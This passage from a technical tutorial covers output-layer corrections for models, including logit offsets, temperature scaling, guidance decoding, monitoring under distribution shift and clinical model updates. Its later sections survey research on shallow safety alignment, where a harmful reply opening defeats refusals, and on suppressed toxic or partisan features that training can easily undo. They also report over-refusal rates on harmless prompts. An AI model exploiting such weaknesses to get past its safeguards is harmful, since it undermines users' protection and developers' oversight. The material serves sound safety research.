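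The 20% figure doesn't apply to other systems. Hu and colleagues often got their best results above 20%, using a different test of uncertainty and scores that adjust the base model's choices instead of replacing them. They also found that harmful prompts produce higher entropy, and so more steering, than ordinary ones. A developer should therefore compare a system's intervention rate with its usual rate on the same kind of prompt.

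### Confident mistakes and suppressed endings

Nudging and BlendIn consult the guide only when the main model is uncertain, so they miss its confident mistakes. If a coding model gives the next token of a malicious program a probability of 95%, neither method intervenes. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) argue in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* that this is common in specialised models, whose expertise also makes them confident in harmful answers. In their test, 18% of a coding model's programs were insecure. BlendIn did not change that figure, and Nudging lowered it to 17%.

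Guidance can also damage correct answers by changing when a model stops. Mathstral, a maths model, solved 79.0% of a set of school problems alone but 27.7% with Qwen3-8B as its guide. The guide made the text continue after Mathstral had finished, and the grading program took a later number as the answer. The right answer appeared in 84.8% of the responses marked wrong. A user might still have found it, so the fall in accuracy overstates the loss of mathematical ability. With Llama-3.1-8B as the guide, almost as many endings were affected but accuracy was 76.1%, so the number of affected endings is a poor measure of the harm.

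Gan and colleagues avoid both problems with CREST, which checks the model's internal vector after a short piece of its reply. If the vector looks unsafe, CREST alters the vectors for the next 50 tokens. This lowered the share of insecure programs to 14%.

### Which of these are output-layer fixes

CREST changes the network's internal computation, so it isn't an output-layer fix. PALC still is one, because it reads the internal vector but changes only the logits, in effect retraining part of the last layer. The main benefits of reading the vector directly are convenience and speed, since the full set of logits already holds most of the vector's information.

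BlendIn and sparse junction steering also qualify, as does ALIGNBEAM's mixing of probabilities. ALIGNBEAM's judge is a separate step that selects among finished replies. But in all four systems, an auditor can no longer read the fix as a short list of numbers, because the correction depends on another network's weights. The table gives the access each system needs and its reported overhead. The overhead figures were measured on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

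| System | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PALC | The base model's last internal vector and a trained network | 1.08 times the usual time |
| ALIGNBEAM | Next-token probabilities from both models | About 2 times with one opening, 5 times with three |
| Sparse junction steering | The base model's probabilities and a trained value model | About ten model runs per steered token |
| BlendIn | The top 100 probabilities from both models | 2.8 times the usual time |

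### When to use them and what to log

A constant correction is usually enough when one early token, such as a refusal marker, determines the behaviour. It may also be enough to change the model's word choice. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) gives each token a fixed score based on how much more often it appears in, for example, polite text than in other text. The method makes high-scoring tokens more likely only when they are already among the model's top candidates, and it needs no second model.

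Per-token guidance is worth using when no single cut-off separates harmful prompts from harmless ones but the guide can distinguish them. A developer can check this by running the guide alone on the labelled prompts. If it refuses the harmless ones too, mixing it in will probably make the main model refuse them as well. The developer should also test a fixed offset and a fixed opening, since ALIGNBEAM barely improved on a fixed opening. If an aligned version of the same model exists, it is likely to work better than guidance. In Gan and colleagues' sample of maths problems, the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 87%, while the unaligned version solved 60% with the best guidance.

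While the system runs, the developer should log the intervention rate for each type of prompt, along with both models' top tokens and probabilities at each intervention. A sudden rise in the rate suggests that the guide is performing poorly. The log should also record reply length and every case in which the guide replaced an end-of-text token, so that someone can check those replies for buried answers. Confident mistakes don't trigger interventions, so people also need to read a random sample of replies in which the guide never intervened.

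## Checking the fix when the inputs change

Every offset, temperature and threshold depends on data the developer collected earlier. After release, the inputs change, for example when a chatbot launches in a new country or a school starts using a tool built for programmers. An old correction can still work after some of these changes but not others, and Bayes' rule shows why.

### The term that label shift leaves out

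The derivation of prior correction assumed that the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Without that assumption, dividing the new posterior by the old one gives:

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × [p_new(x|y) / p_old(x|y)] × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels as before. In logarithms:

z_new(y) = z_old(y) + log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] + log [p_new(x|y) / p_old(x|y)]

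The first logarithm is the familiar offset. The second depends on the input x, so in general no constant can replace it.

Suppose a cold spreads through the clinic's town. The share of infected patients stays at 10%, and 80% of them still cough, but the share of healthy patients who cough rises from 20% to 40%. Of 1,000 patients, 80 infected and 360 healthy ones now cough, so a coughing patient's probability of infection falls from 31% to 18%. The probability for a patient without a cough rises from 2.7% to 3.6%. The log-odds need to change by −0.69 for patients who cough and by +0.29 for those who don't, so adding the same constant to both can't correct them.

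A clinic that assumed label shift would make its predictions even less accurate. It would see 44% of its patients coughing and infer that 40% were infected, because 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The resulting offset would raise a coughing patient's estimated probability of infection from 31% to 73%, when the true figure is 18%.

The extra term can also appear when the inputs come from the same source as before. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, on data with many rare classes. Even with logit adjustment during training, fine-tuning all the weights lowered accuracy on rare classes. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 72.9%, compared with 73.5% when they trained only a new last layer. Full fine-tuning had changed how the few training images of a rare class were spread in the network's internal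 space, so new images of that class no longer followed the same distribution as the training images. Changing only 0.1% to 2% of the weights largely avoided the problem. A developer should therefore recheck an offset after any fine-tuning, even if the users haven't changed.

### Which shifts an offset can follow

An offset can correct for a shift exactly if, for any two classes, the difference between their total corrections (the sum of both logarithms) is the same on every input.

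| What changes | Correction needed | Can an offset supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the class shares | The log ratio of new to old shares | Yes |
| Only the mix of inputs, with p(y\|x) unchanged | None | Yes, an offset of zero |
| The odds of a class, by the same factor on every input | The logarithm of that factor | Yes |
| The odds, by factors that differ between inputs | A different amount for each input | No |

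The second row describes the clinic next to the retirement home, where the extra term exactly cancels the prior correction. The third row would apply if a platform adopted a stricter policy that doubled the odds of moderators calling each post harmful. In general, that offset can't be calculated from class shares, so the developer has to estimate it from labelled posts.

Many practical shifts belong in the last row. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, discuss a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly in deserts. If the animal and the background are independent within each class, the log-odds of "camel" split into three parts:

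log-odds(camel | animal, background) = log-odds(camel | animal) + log-odds(camel | background) − log-odds(camel)

Suppose that cows and camels were equally common in training, and that 95% of the animals on grass were cows and 95% of those on sand were camels. The background then adds −2.9 to the log-odds of camel on grass and +2.9 on sand. In a country where both animals are equally common on both backgrounds, it should add nothing, so the correction is +2.9 for a photograph taken on grass and −2.9 for one taken on sand.

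A constant correction may still give the right class when the needed corrections differ only slightly and don't create contradictory pairs like the leopard and the cat. But the probabilities will be wrong, and so will any decision that depends on them.

### Temperatures fitted before the shift

Temperature scaling has a similar weakness. In the two-class model described earlier, a temperature of 2.9 lowered confidence to 80%, which matched the model's accuracy. If harder inputs arrive and the model is right only 60% of the time with the same log-odds of 4, its confidence stays at 80%. Correcting this would take a temperature of 9.9, but the developer can't know that without labels for the harder inputs.

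Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted temperatures on undistorted images and then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, an image dataset, temperature scaling reduced the median calibration error from 12.7% to 4.9%. The remaining error grew with the distortion and was 18% or more on the worst quarter of the versions. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave a median of 3.7%. On a dataset of clicks on advertisements, where the researchers replaced some of the input categories with random ones, temperature scaling raised the median error from 9.7% to 11.3%.

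Newer networks still have this problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images and then added artificial cloud. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. At that level, scaling slightly raised the average calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. On clean images the average errors had been below 0.04, so the fitted temperatures had little to correct and probably stayed close to 1.

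Passing doubtful cases to a person didn't solve the problem either. Setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence normally raises accuracy on the rest, but the gain shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened, because many of the wrong predictions were confident. Using a Gaussian process as the last layer roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. These tests used synthetic and often severe cloud, so they are better evidence of how badly an old temperature can fail than of how often it does.

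Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied more realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners and photographs from new places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For a single model, they mainly recommend fitting the temperature on the ordinary images plus about 10% as many unrelated ones. They used photographs of textures, even for models that classify medical scans. Adding these images improved calibration on shifted data, and ordinary temperature scaling with them did at least as well as a method designed for such shifts. The unrelated images probably help by pushing the fit towards lower confidence, which would also explain why they often worsen calibration on familiar data.

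Roschewitz and colleagues give different advice for an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the software averages. They recommend fitting a temperature to each model before averaging, and leaving out the unrelated images. They tested only images, so the developer of a text moderator would have to check whether unrelated text has the same effect.

### A temperature for each kind of input

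Calibration error measured over all traffic can hide opposite errors in different groups. Suppose a moderation model reports 80% confidence on every message and handles equal numbers in two languages. If it is right 90% of the time in one language and 70% in the other, the pooled calibration error is zero, but the error within each language is 10 percentage points.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, address this by predicting a temperature for each input. A domain is a group of inputs from one setting, such as one hospital or one language. The method works as follows:

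1. Fit a separate temperature on labelled data from each domain.
2. Record the network's last internal vector for each of those inputs, and pair it with its domain's temperature.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the vector.
4. For a new input, compute the predicted temperature and divide the logits by it.

The software doesn't need to know which domain a new input belongs to. The table shows the average calibration error, in percent, on domains that the researchers did not use for fitting. The network in every row is a ResNet-50.

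| Images | No scaling | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, with various distortions | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Cells, from different experiments | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Landmarks, from different contributors | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The large gain on cells required labelled data from only four experiments. On distorted objects, another network improved only from 4.0 to 3.9, so the benefit varies widely. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when a new domain resembles one of the old domains or a mixture of them. They give no reason to expect it to work in a language unlike any in the fitting data.

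Like PALC, the method is still an output-layer fix. A developer who can't read the internal vectors can use just the first step, setting one temperature for each language or customer that the software can identify.

### How medicine updates its risk models

Medicine has a long record of correcting models that hospitals already use. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, covers 70 papers of advice from 2000 to 2022. Many clinical models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted facts about a patient to get the log-odds of an outcome:

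L = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here α is the intercept and each β is the weight on one fact, such as age. There are three common ways to update the model with data on new patients:

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | L + a | One |
| Intercept and slope | a + b × L | Two |
| Refitting | New α and new β for every fact | One per fact, plus one |

Updating the intercept adds a fixed offset. Multiplying by the slope b is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/b. Only refitting changes the ranking of the patients, except that a negative slope would reverse it.

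*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports all three updates on one model, which predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. On Chinese patients, the intercept update lowered α from −2.465 to −3.119, which roughly halved every patient's predicted odds. The second update also multiplied the weights by about 1.34. Refitting changed the weights much more, moving the one for open-chest surgery from 0.50 to −0.92 and the one for chronic kidney disease from 0.15 to 1.54. Yet the AUROC was 0.694 before the updates and 0.703 after refitting, a difference well within the margin of error. The new weights may partly reflect chance.

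*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) measured how many labels each update needs. The score uses 14 answers on matters such as bullying and sleep to estimate whether a US high-school student has attempted suicide in the past year. Ma, Jia and Zhang fitted it to a 2015 survey and applied it unchanged to four later ones.

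| Survey | Students reporting an attempt | AUROC | Slope needed | Offset needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8.6% | 0.859 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 2017 | 7.4% | 0.860 | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| 2019 | 8.9% | 0.856 | 0.99 | −0.12 |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 0.852 | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| 2023 | 9.5% | 0.860 | 1.01 | −0.15 |

The ranking of students and the spread of the scores stayed almost the same, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four later surveys. An offset was the right fix, even though label shift was not the cause. Between 2015 and 2023, changes in the students' answers raised the average predicted risk by 1.9 percentage points, while the share reporting an attempt rose by only 0.9 points. Prior correction, which uses only that share, would have raised the log-odds by about 0.11 in 2023, when the correct adjustment was a reduction of 0.15. Fitting the offset to labelled cases is therefore safer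 than calculating it from class shares when label shift is in doubt.

Ma and colleagues then repeated each update 50 times with different samples. With 250 labels, which included only about 19 to 27 attempts, refitting cut the AUROC by about 0.04, and the intercept update did better in every repetition. They counted a result as closely calibrated if the remaining offset was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 labels, the intercept update met this standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, depending on the survey, and refitting met it in 22% to 70%. With 2,000 labels, the intercept update met it in 92% to 100%. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it mainly added noise.

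Updating the intercept isn't always enough. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a model of early pregnancy outcomes had been overfitted, so it also needed a new slope. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, fell from 0.172 to 0.165 with a new intercept, and to 0.158 with a new slope as well. Refitting the model lowered it only to 0.157. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also found that regular refitting never beat regular updates of the intercept or slope, and often needed much more data. The guidelines in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warn that these simple updates work poorly when a fact about the patient has a different effect in the new setting. Such a change in effect is the clinical version of an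 extra term that varies with the input.

### New languages, topics and users

A refusal offset can fail in two ways that produce the same error rates. The chatbot in the earlier example separates harmful from harmless prompts with a cut-off of 1.5 on its refusal score. Suppose its users begin to send the same prompts in two other languages.

| Language | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Harmful prompts missed at 1.5 |
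|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 | −0.8, 0.6, 1.2 | 0 of 3 |
| Language A | 0.9, 1.4, 2.1 | −1.8, −0.4, 0.2 | 2 of 3 |
| Language B | 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 | −0.8, 0.6, 1.2 | 2 of 3 |

In language A, every score is 1 point lower, so a cut-off of 0.5 restores perfect separation. In language B, only the harmful prompts have lower scores, and no cut-off separates the groups. The developer needs a better way to score prompts in language B, perhaps using a model that performs well in that language.

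Real models show both patterns. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 61 model configurations with one term for each language as a whole and another for each combination of prompt and language. An offset for each language could correct a gap that applies to the whole language, but not one that varies by prompt. The prompts with the largest prompt-specific gaps were concentrated in categories of physical harm, where a miss may be especially serious. English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of the 61 configurations, depending on the language used as the reference, so a developer can't assume that English is the easiest test of a fix.

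A threshold can work about equally well in different languages. *IndicGuard* (2026), a moderation model trained on 11 Indian languages, had an average F1 of 0.88 on users' messages, and its scores varied little between languages. But similar F1 scores don't show that a stated probability means the same thing in each language, which matters if the developer sets the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is.

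*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that moderation models' safety scores change even when someone rephrases a text within a single language without changing its meaning, and that smaller models are less consistent. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores also improved their calibration. Before relying on a threshold, a developer can rewrite some labelled prompts in the style of the new users and count how many scores cross it.

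A change of topic or users may alter the share of harmful prompts, the kinds of harmful prompts or both. If a chatbot for programmers opens to the public, requests about "killing a process" become rarer among the harmless prompts, and medical questions become more common. An offset based only on the new share of harmful prompts would ignore that change. Some users also change their wording on purpose. If the cut-off is more lenient in one language, people who want harmful answers have a reason to switch to that language.

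### A monitoring routine

Before looking at the error rates, the developer should divide the traffic into slices, such as languages, topics and types of user. Each slice needs enough traffic for a useful sample, so the developer may have to merge rare languages. For each slice, the developer then saves a reference set from the time of the original fit, with its scores and labels. If the score is not already a probability of harm, a logistic regression on the reference set can convert it.

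The next step is to compare each slice's new scores with its reference scores every week or month. Useful figures are the average score, the share of prompts above the threshold and the share just below it. This comparison needs no labels, but it can't identify the cause of a change. High scores could become more common because more prompts are harmful, or because more harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. An unchanged distribution also doesn't prove that the fix still works. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, many predictions stayed confident after they had become wrong.

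Faults in the data supply deserve a separate check. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI systems after release, found that missing inputs and delayed data often appeared before calibration got worse, and that calibration usually failed before the AUROC did. For a chatbot, the equivalents might be a truncated conversation, a changed system prompt or a new model version from the provider.

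People should then label a small sample from each slice. With the slope held at 1, the standard error of the estimated offset is approximately

1 / √(Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i))

where p_i is the corrected probability that prompt i is harmful. With 200 prompts near 50%, the standard error is 0.14. With 200 prompts near 2%, it is 0.5, which is too large to be much use. The developer can therefore take more prompts with uncertain scores. Choosing prompts by score doesn't bias the offset if one offset really suits the whole slice, whereas choosing them by their labels does. Some of the sample should still come from prompts with very high and very low scores, since confident mistakes occur there. If an LLM judge supplies the labels, people need to check its error rates in each slice, because it may be worse at some languages too.

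The developer should write the rule for refitting before seeing the results. A reasonable one is to make the smallest change that fits the fault:

| Result in a slice | Response |
|---|---|
| Offset near 0, slope near 1, AUROC steady | Keep the current fix |
| Offset has moved, slope near 1, AUROC steady | Fit a new offset for the slice |
| Slope has moved, AUROC steady | Fit a new offset and temperature |
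| AUROC has clearly fallen | Send more cases to people, and retrain or replace the score |

How large an offset error is acceptable depends on the decision. An error of 0.1 changes a probability of 10% to about 11%, which may matter little in a writing tool but a great deal if thousands of prompts have scores close to the threshold. With a large enough sample, even a trivial error is statistically significant. If a small sample gives a wide confidence interval, the developer needs more labels before concluding that the fix is sound. If the developer checks 20 slices with 95% intervals, about one will raise a false alarm in each round, so a borderline result calls for a second sample before any change. Any new offset or temperature also needs a test on labelled prompts that were not used to fit it.

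## What stays inside the model after the output is corrected

An output-layer fix doesn't change the network's earlier computation, so the cause of the original fault may remain even when the output passes every test. Whether that matters depends on what people do with the model afterwards.

### A blocked label

In 2015, Google's new Photos app tagged a photograph of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised (ANSA, *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'*, 2015) and then stopped the app from using the label. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images. Searches found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. A later test in The New York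 Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) also found no gorillas, and by then searches for baboons and orangutans failed too.

Blocking a label has the same effect as giving it an offset of minus infinity. The block kept the app from applying the "gorilla" label to people, but it also kept users from finding their pictures of gorillas, and it did not fix the cause of the error. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training images had included too few photographs of Black people. A model that confuses two kinds of picture will still confuse them after a label is blocked, and the label with the next-highest score may be just as offensive. That may be why Google also blocked the names of other apes and monkeys.

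There is still a good argument for blocking the label. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing it "at least for a while", because few people need it and a mistake does great harm. The threshold rule for errors of unequal harm also supports the block. If a wrong "gorilla" label is a million times as bad as a missing one, the app should use the label only when its probability is above 99.9999%, and checking that a model is calibrated at that level would take millions of labelled photographs.

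A permanent block hides whether anyone has repaired the underlying fault. Google said it had diversified its image datasets, but nobody outside the company could tell whether its software still mistook people for gorillas. In the 2023 test, Google Lens, a separate product, did not name a gorilla in a photograph but offered other photographs of gorillas as visual matches, so the software could apparently still recognise the animal.

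### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training changes a model's weights, but its effect on the output can look like that of an output-layer fix. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this effect token by token. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by another model. At every position in the answer, they gave the same preceding text to an aligned model and its base model, and computed the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

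The aligned models' refusals were also very uniform. Llama's chat version began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues therefore gave the base models, which had no safety training, such an opening and let them continue the reply. The table shows the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge rated harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
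|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A fixed five-word opening made the base models about as safe on these requests as the aligned ones. But the test included only harmful requests, and the ALIGNBEAM tests showed that a fixed opening also makes models refuse harmless ones. Safety training adds the ability to choose which prompts to refuse.

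Once a shallowly aligned model has started a response badly, the rest of that response may be little safer than the base model's.

"Shallow" here refers to position in the response, not depth in the network. Chaudhury (2025), in *ALIGNMENT IS LOCALIZED*, studied depth in the network in Llama-3.2-1B. The method, activation patching, copies internal vectors from one run of a network into another to find which ones affect the output. Copying vectors from the tuned model into the base model made the base model favour the replies that people had preferred. Vectors from the middle layers produced most of this effect, and those from the last layers produced little. The study is weak evidence because it covers one pair of small models and 80 pairs of replies, but it fits the idea that training can change computation well before the output layer, even if the change shows mainly in the first few tokens.

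### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues offer a practical explanation. People who write training examples don't naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalise what follows a harmful opening.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical explanation. Let h_t be the expected harm of the complete response, given its first t tokens. The "harm information" at position t is the average squared change in this expectation when the model adds token t:

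I_t = E[(h_t − h_{t−1})²]

Suppose half of a model's replies to a harmful request open with a refusal and are harmless, while the other half comply and are harmful. The expected harm starts at 0.5 and moves to 0 or 1 with the first token, so the harm information at the first position, I_1, is 0.25. Later tokens don't change the expectation, so the harm information at their positions is zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that affects the outcome, and proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. Training uses this gradient to update the weights.

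If half of the complying replies turn back at token 20 and end harmlessly, the expected harm starts at 0.25 and moves to 0 or 0.5 with the first token. If it rises to 0.5, it changes again at token 20, to 0 or 1. The harm information is 0.0625 at the first token and 0.125 at the twentieth, so training has more signal at the later position. If the model never turned back, training would have no signal at token 20.

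The next-token rule for reweighting whole responses leads to the same conclusion. Once the opening has settled whether a response is harmful, every candidate token has the same future weight, so the best correction to later tokens is zero. A shallow model is therefore optimal for the goal its developers set, and training it longer on that goal would not make it deeper.

Young's theorem explains why the direct pressure from training fades at later tokens, but it can't predict exactly how a given model will behave at token 200. The opening of a real reply often leaves the outcome undecided, since a reply that begins with a warning can still go on to give dangerous details. A network also uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the first token can alter later ones too.

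### Making the change deeper

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained a model on refusals that start late. They built 256 examples, each made of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, and the other half to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier replies, to keep it helpful.

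The retrained Llama model continued to differ from the base model much further into harmful answers than the original chat model did. When given the start of a harmful answer, the original chat model continued it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the length of that start. The retrained model did so in 3% to 5%. Retraining reduced the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

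Young arrives at a similar remedy from the theory, by adding a penalty whenever the model fails to begin a refusal partway through a harmful text. Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal solution turns out to be an offset:

log-odds of starting a refusal = base model's log-odds + β

where β depends on the size of the penalty. With β = 5, a base probability of 1% becomes 60%, but one of 0.01% becomes only 1.5%. The penalty therefore has to be much larger where the base model would almost never turn back.

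Adding this offset at every token while the model runs, instead of training the model, would also interrupt harmless replies. If the chance of starting a refusal at any one token of a recipe is 0.01%, an offset of 5 raises it to 1.5%, and a 300-token recipe would then be interrupted about 99% of the time. Training can teach a model to start refusing after harmful text and carry on after a list of ingredients. Young warns that even then, stopping in the middle of an answer may sometimes be worse than finishing it with some context.

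### Moving the decision instead

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text governs the rest of the reply, and they choose which stretch. Their model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then the word COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The decision word works like a refusal token, except that the model writes it after assessing the request. The method is meant for harmful requests that a user spreads over several innocent-looking messages.

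The researchers knew from the start which training conversations were harmful and which were harmless. In the simpler version, the model earned a reward if its last decision matched the known type and a reply followed, so no judge was needed. The table shows that version's results, with refusals of harmless prompts on two test sets in the last two columns.

| Model | Safe replies, average of five tests | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
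|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With the new format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| With format and training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With the new format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| With format and training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The gain in safety is large, but both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, so it is hard to accept Ma and colleagues' description of the downside as modest. The simulated attackers also followed fixed scripts, so the defence may work less well against people who adapt to it.

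With the same format, the KL divergence between the model before and after training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision word and then faded as the reply went on. The design therefore moves the decisive text to a better place but does not extend the training's influence over the whole reply. The decision word controls what follows. When the researchers forced it to be REFUSE, the reply was safe every time, even in the untrained model. When they removed the decision line and kept the assessment, safety against human attackers fell below that of the original Llama model.

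### Toxic language in GPT-2

Token probabilities can show where training changes a model's output, but finding out what it leaves unchanged inside the model requires looking at the network itself. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, examined GPT-2 medium, a small model from before the era of chatbots. The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors, to recognise toxic comments. They then used it to find vectors in the network's weights that make insults and swear words more likely whenever the network activates them.

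Lee and colleagues next used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxic vectors were almost unchanged, but small changes across many layers made the network activate them less. They call this accumulated shift an "offset", but it acts on internal vectors, not on logits. They could also easily undo the training's effect, because the model had kept its ability to write toxic text.

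They also tried a much cruder fix, subtracting the probe's direction from the original model's last internal vector. Apart from a rescaling step before the output, this adds a fixed offset to each token's logit, whatever the prompt. Toxicity consists largely of using certain words, and this nearly constant correction lowered it to 0.245, which is 85% of the reduction that preference training achieved. It harmed the model's ordinary predictions about as much as training did.

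### Party politics in Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, asked a similar question about political bias in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a probe on the aligned model's internal vectors for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probe found a direction that separates Republicans from Democrats with an AUROC of 0.935. Tam then gave 84 prompts to the model before and after alignment training. Given the prompt "Medicare for All would", the base model wrote that it would be a disaster for the American people, while the aligned model described the proposal neutrally. The range of scores along the partisan direction was 1.75 for the base model and 0.40 for the aligned model.

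Tam also split the internal vectors into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Five features matched clear political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They were occasionally active in the base model, but in the aligned model all five stayed at exactly zero on all 84 prompts. When Tam pushed the internal vectors along two of these features, the base model began to write partisan text, but the aligned model stayed balanced.

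Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the text. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A probe could hardly sort the tweets so well if the aligned model no longer represented party. But earlier work that Tam cites changed the aligned model's political stance by pushing along the whole partisan direction instead of a single feature, so the connection was weakened but not cut.

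"Intact" is also too strong for the network's activity as a whole. On an average prompt, only 28% of the active features were the same in the base and aligned versions. Tam reports that the pushes moved the partisan score equally in both, but this follows from adding the same vector to each and isn't evidence about training. The study covers a single model. The probe came from the aligned version, so the base version's scores can't reliably be read as left or right.

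Both studies found that training can suppress a behaviour while the model keeps the knowledge behind it. Unlike an output-layer fix, the training changed at least some of the internal vectors.

### What unchanged vectors are good for

Because an output offset leaves the network unchanged, a developer can restore the original model by deleting a few numbers. The knowledge that remains in the network may also be worth keeping. A moderation model has to recognise toxic language to flag it, and a chatbot needs information about what each party believes to describe a dispute fairly.

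Sometimes a model retains the right answer even when its output is wrong. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models that accept both sound and text. In one example, a recording contains a continuous alarm, the accompanying text says the sound is not constant, and the model is asked whether it is. With misleading text like this, the models gave the answer supported by the recording only 18.0% of the time. With the recording alone, they did so 76.6% of the time. In most cases, the models had extracted the right answer from the sound, but the text had overridden it.

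Using activation patching, Gao and colleagues located the problem close to the output. They selected cases in which a model was right without the text and wrong with it. Copying the internal vector at the answer position from the run without the text into the run with it restored the right answer in 81% of these cases on average. Copying the vectors at the positions of the recording restored it in none.

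The output scores contained nearly the same information. For each possible answer, the researchers compared the difference between its scores in the two runs with the effect of the copied vector. The rank correlation averaged 0.93 over 12 combinations of model and task. Shifting the scores in the direction of the difference rescued 92.3% of cases on average, with results ranging from 70% to 100%. That average appears to describe selected cases like those in the patching test, so it doesn't mean that a correction can fix 92% of all conflicts. A high rank correlation also gives only the direction of the correction, not its size.

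Their practical rule limits the size by staying between the two runs:

z′ = z_text + α × (z_sound − z_text)

Here z_text holds the logits with the misleading text, z_sound holds the logits without it, and α is between 0 and 1. The rule sets α to zero when the two runs agree and raises it when the run without the text is more confident. If the wrong answer leads by 2 with the text and the right answer leads by 3 without it, α must exceed 2/5 to change the answer. Because the correction differs from input to input, it is closer to guidance from a second model than to a fixed offset, although both runs use the same network.

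On three of the tasks, fine-tuning raised average accuracy to 65.3% when text and sound conflicted. The rule raised it to 54.0%, which is 76% of fine-tuning's gain. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy by 11 points on inputs where text and sound agreed, while the researchers tuned their rule to keep that loss below 5 points. The rule requires a second run of the model, which nearly doubled the time per answer in one test.

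The rule did worst at recognising emotions in speech, where it reached 20.5% and fine-tuning reached 40.5%. Without misleading text, the models were right about emotions only about half the time, so the rule often had no correct answer to recover.

### When the leftovers matter

Knowledge that remains in the model after its output is corrected is useful if the developer wants to recover it, but it is a risk if somebody else can. A developer should expect it to cause trouble in three situations.

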